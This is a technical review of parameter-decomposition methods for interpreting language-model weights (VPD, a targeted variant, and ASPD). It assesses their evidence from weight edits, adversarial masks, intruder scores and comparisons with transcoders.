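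The lookup table described earlier, with a separate component for each training input, shows why simple masks are too lenient. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so that its output is 2x, and there are two training inputs. The decomposition has a component of 2 for each input and a filler of −2 that makes the sum correct. On either input, the component for that input gives the right output by itself. But a researcher who combines the two explanations and keeps both components gets 4x, twice the right answer. On the first input, with its own component kept, masks on the second component and the filler can produce anything from 0 to 4x. A strict test correctly rejects this decomposition.

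Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an unrestricted search for damaging masks causes the opposite problem in networks with more circuits than neurons. On any input, the unused circuits still add small interference effects, which mostly cancel. The search can remove the effects that lower the output and keep those that raise it, as in the earlier example where 10,000 effects of 0.01 each produced an error of 50. To prevent this, the decomposition would have to mark nearly every circuit as important on every input, even though it seems right to describe only a few as in use.

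The shared masks in VPD's evaluation reduce this problem. If the 10,000 effects have independent random signs on each input, the best masks shared across 128 inputs give an average error of only about 3.5. An effect that has the same sign on every input still contributes its full size to the average error.

This reasoning makes the large divergences after 160 and 320 steps harder to dismiss. Bushnaq and colleagues measured them with masks shared across 128 texts, so chance interference on a single text cannot fully explain them. They acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that it could be made much more robust.

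They do not know how much would be enough. They suggest considering which removals somebody might want to make. For example, an engineer who wants a model to forget biology would remove pieces that matter only for biology. The engineer would not choose pieces to disrupt a sentence about cooking, so masks that only a dedicated search can find may never occur in practice. If such masks do occur but affect only a few inputs, the damage is limited.

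This is sensible advice for editing, but it makes the boundary depend on the purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the unused circuits in their example are slightly involved in the output, and that leaving them out trades a little accuracy for a much shorter description. With a stronger search or a lower tolerance for error, more pieces would count as important. The network determines neither this cutoff nor the value of α used for grouping. The trade-off also matters for safety, because someone who wants to guarantee that a model cannot behave in a certain way has more reason to worry about rare combinations than someone who wants a readable summary.

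### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Editing requires more than removal because the researcher has to predict a new behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Characters such as ":" and "=" have many other uses, so always putting "o" after them would spoil ordinary text.

They found six pieces in one matrix of the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one of them, UVᵀ, and replaced its writing direction. If u is the direction that raises the score of "o" at the model's output, scaled to length one, the edited matrix is

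W' = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ,

where α here sets the strength of the edit. On an activation x, the edit changes the matrix's output by −(V·x)(U + αu). For this piece, V·x is negative on emoticons, so the edit pushes the output towards "o". Where V·x is close to zero, almost nothing changes.

The edit worked. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to keep predictions on the surrounding text unchanged. They measured how much each method changed the predictions for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and for all text on which the piece was not important.

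With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no further training and was the first technique the researchers tried, but the task favoured it. They chose the task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons, and they call the example "cherry picked". LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, since they used the emoticon piece to select its training examples.

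Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges the gap in performance but presents the edit as showing that VPD "identifies real computational machinery". This conclusion is too strong. The edit discards the piece's original writing direction, so its success shows only that the reading direction V separates emoticons from other text well enough to be useful. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, more cautiously treats successful editing as "some evidence" of real structure. Its results improved when the author switched to fine-tuning a single piece whose description mentioned only German.

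### Decomposing a model for chosen inputs

Researchers who want to edit one behaviour may not need to decompose the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, describes a method for finding only the components the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, called the target data.

Running VPD on the target data alone leaves the pieces underdetermined. A piece affects an activation x only through V·x, so if n is a direction perpendicular to every activation in the target data, V and V + n give the same result on all of it. The prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" give each matrix at most five activations, so V can vary freely in at least 763 of 768 dimensions. Any of these choices of V reproduces the model's output on the two prompts, but depending on the choice, removing the piece could have almost any effect on other text.

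The targeted method therefore trains on a second stream of data as well, which it draws from the model's ordinary training text. For each matrix, a test run uses

W' = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m_Δ(W − Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ),

where the last bracket is the catch-all component Δ. On target data, the adversarial masks also cover Δ, so the learned pieces must produce the right output without its help. On ordinary text, Δ always stays in place, so m_Δ is 1 and the formula becomes

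W' = W − Σ (1 − mᵢ)UᵢVᵢᵀ.

This is the original matrix with parts of the learned pieces removed. Training therefore directly tests whether removing a piece disturbs the model's output on ordinary text. If it does, the method must either change the piece or mark it as important on that text, which adds to the penalty. Mechanisms that the model uses only on ordinary text end up in Δ, where they add no penalty because Δ does not count towards minimality.

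With CSS code as the target, the method needed about 7% of the compute of the full VPD decomposition and found 1,638 pieces, about 90 of which were used for each token. When the researchers ran the four-layer model with only these pieces, its predictions for CSS stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 for every other language they tested. On English text, the reduced model tended to predict "the" repeatedly. This collapse is expected because the method could move everything CSS does not need into Δ.

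Removing pieces from the full model is a harder test. Many of the 1,638 pieces are also used for other kinds of text, so the researchers shortlisted those that are common in CSS but rare elsewhere. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such a piece made predictions worse for CSS but did not change them for other languages.

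The researchers then decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. Their target data were the two import prompts, which the model normally completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 pieces, some needed for only one prompt and others for both. Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. The researchers also decomposed the model using the target data alone. Those pieces reproduced the two completions, but removing them badly damaged the model's performance on other text, as expected from the argument about V + n.

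In the last experiment, they exchanged what the "numpy" and "pandas" pieces write. They chose two pairs of pieces, one in the attention and one among the neurons of the same layer, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. They also rescaled them, so that on the "numpy" prompt the edited piece writes what the "pandas" piece normally writes on its own prompt:

(V_pd · x_pd)U_pd.

The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence was below 0.1, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The training had not optimised for such a swap. The researchers tried it only on these two pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. They acknowledge that short, memorised phrases are an easy target and that other knowledge may be harder to edit.

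### What a successful edit can distinguish

Some kinds of edit reveal more about boundaries than others. In the earlier example of the identity matrix with inputs on the two axes, the aligned pair of pieces and the pair rotated by 45 degrees add up to the same matrix, but they respond differently to some edits.

| Edit | Input | Output, aligned pair | Output, rotated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both pieces | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
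| Remove both pieces | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Remove one piece | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Remove one piece | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Swap writing directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Swap writing directions | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Removing a whole group has the same effect however the group is divided, because only the sum of its pieces matters. Erasing the "np" completion by removing all its pieces is therefore evidence for the group's outer boundary but not for the boundaries inside it. Swapping pieces is more informative because it exchanges the outputs of the aligned pair but only reverses the sign of one output in the rotated pair. If the "numpy" and "pandas" pieces had been mixtures of each other, the swap in the 12-layer model would probably have failed.

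That is evidence for a boundary between the two completions, but it does not show that either piece is a single mechanism. With narrow target data, a decomposition can merge several mechanisms into one piece, which would pass the same test as long as all its parts serve the same prompt. With only two prompts, the inputs are also close to the favourable case in which minimality already determines the pieces.

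The emoticon edit does less to distinguish VPD's pieces from other ways of dividing the matrix. Six pieces in the same matrix respond to emoticons and hardly to anything else. Any weighted sum of their reading directions also hardly responds to other text, and it responds to emoticons unless the parts cancel. An edit that uses such a mixture could be just as specific. With enough examples, LoRA also found a change to the same matrix that had the intended effect with fewer side effects, although nothing required that change to follow VPD's pieces. The edit is therefore evidence that VPD's pieces are useful for editing the model, but not that they are its only possible units.

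A direct test would rotate the learned pieces among themselves and repeat the edits, much as Ma and colleagues did with the directions of sparse autoencoders. No such test of VPD or the targeted method is known, though one may exist. The closest is the comparison with pieces trained on target data alone, which rules out alternative decompositions that interfere with ordinary text but not those that divide the same specific pieces differently. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* examines which pieces belong together, but doesn't test whether the pieces themselves are the right ones. Mayner kept the released decompositions fixed and varied only the similarity measure used to group their pieces. He had predicted that a measure based on output gradients would recover the known groups best, but one based on the pieces' tendency to be in use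 together did better.

The missing test would not take much compute. Researchers could replace U and V for the six emoticon pieces with UR and VR⁻ᵀ, which leaves the sum of the pieces unchanged, then learn new importances and repeat the edit with each new piece. If the rotated pieces needed more importance per token, did worse under adversarial masks or caused more side effects, that would support the original boundaries in a way no published edit yet does. Researchers could also use the five VPD runs that Bushnaq and colleagues trained from different random starts. If a second run contains an emoticon piece that points in a clearly different direction but works equally well, a successful edit does not require a unique decomposition.

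## Evidence from comparisons with activation-based methods

An edit that works with pieces of the weights might have worked just as well with units taken from activations. To find out what decomposing the weights adds, Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on their small language model. Other researchers have since combined the two approaches and report much better scores than VPD's on larger models.

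### Fewer units for the same output

If two decompositions reproduce a network equally well and their units are about equally complex, the one that uses fewer units gives the shorter explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers (which contain its neurons) with only the units each method marked as active, and measured how much the model's loss rose.

Units are hard to count fairly because VPD splits each of an MLP layer's two weight matrices separately and transcoders do not. The units also differ in size. A VPD piece of one of these matrices has 3,840 numbers, while an ordinary transcoder unit has 1,536. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measured sparsity in three ways, counting units per module, units per reconstructed layer and numbers in active units. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity on all three measures.

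However, VPD had an advantage because it was trained on the model's final predictions, which the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. The score is also weak evidence about the boundaries between mechanisms. The lookup table described earlier reproduces every training output with a single component, so it would score better on the training data than any decomposition that does separate mechanisms.

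### Training every method on the final predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues then trained transcoders on the final predictions as well. When transcoders replace several layers at once, each can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations containing errors from earlier replacements (propagated errors). A transcoder that computes what its layer computes should do about equally well either way. The table gives the rise in loss.

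| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when transcoders are tested under the same conditions they were trained in. With 16 active units per layer, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But they do very badly when the test conditions differ from training. A loss increase of 0.42 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 4.4%, while an increase of 3.5 lowers it to 0.2%.

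Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together partly learn to compensate for one another's errors. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the transcoders' units as the model's own mechanisms. VPD does not have this problem, because its training tests many partial removals of its pieces, and those pieces are parts of the original weights.

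This stability is evidence that VPD correctly identifies which part of a matrix is needed for a given token, but not that it divides that part into the right pieces, because the loss depends only on the sum of the pieces.

### Spotting the intruder

Researchers often measure how interpretable a unit is with intruder detection. They give a language model several texts that activate the unit and one that does not, and the model has to pick out the odd one. This is easy if the unit responds to a recognisable kind of text.

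VPD's scores improved greatly when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances of 0.1 or less. They consider this fair because dropping the pieces with these weak importances hardly affects predictions, raising the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. With this threshold, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than those trained on the final predictions.

The test measures only when a unit is active, not what the unit writes. It also favours narrow units, so a lookup table with one component for each group of nearly identical texts would score almost perfectly. For inputs along three directions at 120 degrees, the three tied pairs of pieces would score the same if the judge could distinguish the three kinds of input equally well. A high score therefore means that a unit has a clear label, but several conflicting decompositions can have units with clear labels.

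### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Before VPD, Christensen and Riggs Smith applied SPD to the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

When the data is only two sentences, most of the network is not needed, so training can take a shortcut by building a new circuit from the spare weights. For example, a few pieces in the last layer could write the answer directly and make everything before them look unimportant. Christensen and Riggs Smith saw signs of this. They added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced, so that a shortcut could not depend on any one layer being replaced.

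The decomposition used 96 pieces. Two pieces in the first MLP layer were active only for "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". To test a piece with writing direction u and reading direction v, both of length one, they edited the original matrix:

W' = W − (u·Wv)uvᵀ.

After this edit, an activation along v no longer produces output along u. The edits sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on the other sentence or on a set of 100 other facts. For basketball, the effect was largest when the edit used the directions of both pieces. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had broken the link from the athlete to the sport but not the link from the sport to the athlete.

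Christensen and Riggs Smith compared this with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores activations one place at a time to see where the answer returns. Causal tracing pointed to a range of MLP layers, from the first to the sixth. When they removed the whole layer where editing the fact works best, the model kept the fact, so they concluded that it is not stored there. That conclusion is premature because another layer may compensate for the loss. They also could not test the first layer this way, because removing it destroys the model.

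The evidence for the exact pieces is limited because, as with the two import prompts, so little data leaves most of a reading direction free to vary. The small side effects are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the edit removes only what W itself carries between two directions, which is usually little. The large drop in the right sport is better evidence that the pieces matter. Christensen and Riggs Smith describe their evaluation as qualitative and task-specific, and they did not compare the pieces with units from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

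### Letting activations choose the pieces

A weight matrix has many possible decompositions. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai propose using activations to choose among them. Their ideal is a decomposition in which each piece has a causal link to only a few activation features. Checking this directly would take too much computation, since 24,576 pieces and as many features make about 604 million pairs.

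Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), pairs each piece with one feature from the start. An encoder reads an activation r from the model's main activation vector, close to the matrix under study. It returns a long list of numbers s₁ to s_C, of which about 32 per token are above zero and the rest are zero. Each number has two uses. As in a sparse autoencoder, it helps to rebuild the activation from a dictionary of directions d:

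r ≈ Σ s_c d_c.

The piece U_cV_cᵀ is on if s_c is above zero and off otherwise. For the matrix's actual input x, the contributions (V_c·x)U_c of the pieces that are on must add up to the matrix's output Wx.

Training reduces both errors together. The second is a local loss, which does not depend on later layers. VPD's training signal has to travel back from the final predictions, which Cao and colleagues expect to be harder in deep models. ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to W and that training test what happens when inactive pieces are turned back on.

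For the identity matrix with three input directions at 120 degrees, for example, ASPD can use the three full-size pieces v₁v₁ᵀ, v₂v₂ᵀ and v₃v₃ᵀ. VPD's criteria rule these out because they add up to 1.5 times the matrix. With these pieces, each input needs only one, and the three-way tie disappears.

The reading directions also lose some of their meaning. The piece for v₁ = (1, 0) is on only for v₁, so replacing its reading direction with (1, 7) leaves both errors at zero. Subtracting the original piece from the identity turns v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87), while subtracting the altered one turns it into (−6.06, 0.87). In a real model, a piece is on for many different inputs, which narrows the choice of V, but none of ASPD's losses requires V to give zero on inputs where the piece is off.

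### Scores on three larger models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the matrix into the neurons of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small, a matrix out of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a single-matrix transcoder. The table gives the intruder scores; guessing would score 0.2.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
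|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importances above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with a local loss, importances above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The main comparison uses VPD's scores without a threshold. With the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, VPD matches the transcoder on GPT-2, but it stays near chance on the two larger models. Many VPD pieces for Gemma were also active on the same words, with an average overlap of 0.44 between pairs, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Because the pieces are both unrecognisable and redundant, it seems more likely that training failed than that VPD found valid boundaries of a different kind.

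For the editing test, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked one of its features as the target. They subtracted from the weights the pieces with the largest estimated effect on the target, then measured the target's share of the total change across all features. The table gives this share and, in brackets, its ratio to the share from subtracting the same number of randomly chosen pieces.

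| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 4.0% (3.1) | 1.3% (2.7) | 5.3% (6.7) |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 4.9% (3.0) | 1.2% (4.3) | 5.0% (2.5) |
| VPD | 1.7% (0.9) | 0.4% (0.5) | 2.0% (0.9) |

When an edit had several targets, the ratio on Qwen was 11.1 for ASPD and 0.8 for VPD. A share of 5% is large when the autoencoder has tens of thousands of features. On Qwen, the targeted edits were about equally specific for ASPD and the transcoder, and ASPD's lead comes almost entirely from the random edits, whose share works out to roughly 0.8% for ASPD and 2% for the transcoder.

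The test favors ASPD in other ways too. The features that define success come from a sparse autoencoder, and ASPD learns its own pieces alongside one. The test also measures only the matrix's output, where VPD's pieces can have any effect in directions that later layers ignore, so VPD can score worse for changes that don't affect the model's predictions. Even so, choosing VPD's pieces for their effect on a feature should have worked better than choosing them at random, but it didn't.

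A study by Cao and colleagues of all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small relies less on sparse autoencoders. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that lead the model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One of these heads attends from the final "to" to the repeated name "John", which helps later heads avoid that name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the original weights greatly weakened this attention, which is direct evidence that the two pieces correspond to something in the weights. However, Cao and colleagues had selected the pieces for their contribution to this attention, and did not test whether dividing the same matrices differently would have worked as well.

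### How far to trust VPD's low scores

Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, but their settings were quite different from those recommended by its inventors, Bushnaq and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using no more than about twice as many pieces as a matrix needs, and they used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape as the one in GPT-2. Cao and colleagues used 24,576 for the GPT-2 matrix. They trained on 2 billion tokens, whereas the main VPD run used about 13 billion. They also kept the sparsity coefficient and learning rate the same for all three models, though Bushnaq and colleagues usually retune both.

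Besides applying the thresholds, Cao and colleagues tried to improve VPD by adjusting its sparsity penalty automatically during training. This version scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, slightly below the version without automatic adjustment. They also added ASPD's local loss, which helped somewhat on the larger models, as the table shows. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the gap, but none of these changes closed it.

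In an online post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The results on Gemma and Qwen count against this claim, at least for researchers who do not retune VPD extensively. Bushnaq and colleagues do not appear to have replied. A fairer comparison would apply ASPD to the four-layer model on which Bushnaq and colleagues tuned VPD, and report both the error under adversarial masks and the intruder scores.

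Cao and colleagues also tested the losses they had dropped. On Qwen, requiring the transcoder's pieces to add up to W lowered its intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36. Adding random ablations instead lowered it to 0.22, the same as VPD's. These lower scores do not by themselves mean worse boundaries, because narrow units score well on the intruder test, including some that the requirements are meant to rule out.

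The editing results are harder to dismiss. Random ablations should make pieces easier to remove cleanly, but they reduced the transcoder's share on Qwen from 5.0% to 1.8%. In VPD with the local loss, removing the ablation losses reduced the share from 2.1% to 0.1%, and the share also fell on the other two models. The same kind of loss therefore helped VPD but hurt the transcoder. Cao and colleagues still think it may provide useful modularity, and leave adapting it to ASPD for future work.

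### Whether a transcoder decomposes the weights

According to Cao and colleagues, a transcoder is a special case of their formulation and therefore counts as parameter decomposition. A transcoder unit reads along V, applies a ReLU and writes along U. When V·x is positive, the unit contributes (V·x)U, which is exactly what the piece UVᵀ contributes when it is on. Otherwise the unit contributes nothing, like a piece that is off. ASPD becomes a transcoder if the same direction V determines both whether a piece is on and how much it reads.

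This works for a transcoder that imitates a single matrix. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced the method with transcoders that imitate a whole MLP layer, which has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Those transcoders' units don't correspond to any single matrix that the pieces could decompose.

Even for one matrix, the pieces need not add up to the weights. Suppose the matrix is the single number 1, so that its output equals its input x. A transcoder can reproduce this perfectly with two units:

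x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

One transcoder unit has V = 1 and U = 1, and the other has V = −1 and U = −1. Each gives a piece of the weight equal to 1, so the pieces add up to 2, although the real weight is 1. The transcoder uses one piece for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. But subtracting either piece from the real weight leaves 0, which makes the output 0 for every input. So the transcoder does not correctly show when the network needs each piece.

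The claim therefore holds only if any set of rank-one pieces with switches counts as a parameter decomposition. Under the stricter definition that APD, SPD and VPD share, this transcoder fails both parameter faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness.

### Whether the ambiguity comes back

Goodfire, like Chughtai and Bushnaq, turned to weights partly because activations reflect the dataset as well as the computation. If researchers use a sparse code of the activations to set the boundaries between pieces, the code's arbitrary divisions can carry over to the weights.

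In the earlier example of the blue square, red square, blue circle and red circle, consider the case where each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A matrix that responds only to colour, outputting u for blue and −u for red, has rank one, so it can be a single piece that every object needs. Splitting it into a blue piece and a red piece is equally sparse. But VPD's criteria don't allow a split into four pieces, each needed for one object. The activations for the blue square and red circle have the same sum as those for the red square and blue circle, so a piece that outputs zero for three of the objects also outputs zero for the fourth.

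ASPD can make the four-way split because the sparsest code has one entry per object, and each entry can switch on its own piece, which makes both errors zero. The decomposition then contains separate pieces for blue squares and blue circles, even though the matrix ignores shape.

Something similar may have happened in GPT-2. Cao and colleagues found many pieces that respond to a token following a name, but only a few of them mattered for the "Mary" prompt. They suggest that this could be feature splitting, or that the pieces differ in ways the researchers do not yet understand. Their experiment also used one shared code for each layer's query, key and value matrices, which forced pieces with the same index in the three matrices to be active on the same tokens. That agreement comes from the experiment's design, so it is not evidence that the pieces form a group in the network.

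The results also depend on which activations the encoder reads. When it read the matrix's own input, as a transcoder does, many pieces were rarely active and responded to unrelated tokens. Cao and colleagues therefore chose the main activation vector, which carries more information, including some that the matrix may never use. They assume that a piece paired with an unused feature will have very small weights. For MLP matrices, the encoder could also read the activations after the layer, which would define the pieces by what they write. They did not systematically compare these choices.

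Activations do constrain the decomposition. The local loss determines what the active pieces must write in total, even in directions that VPD leaves free, and a sparse code can break ties like the one at 120 degrees. But sparse codes vary with the random start and the size of the dictionary, and Cao and colleagues do not report whether repeated runs of ASPD agree. Comparing runs would require checking the weight pieces as well as the features, because two runs could learn the same feature and still pair it with different reading directions.
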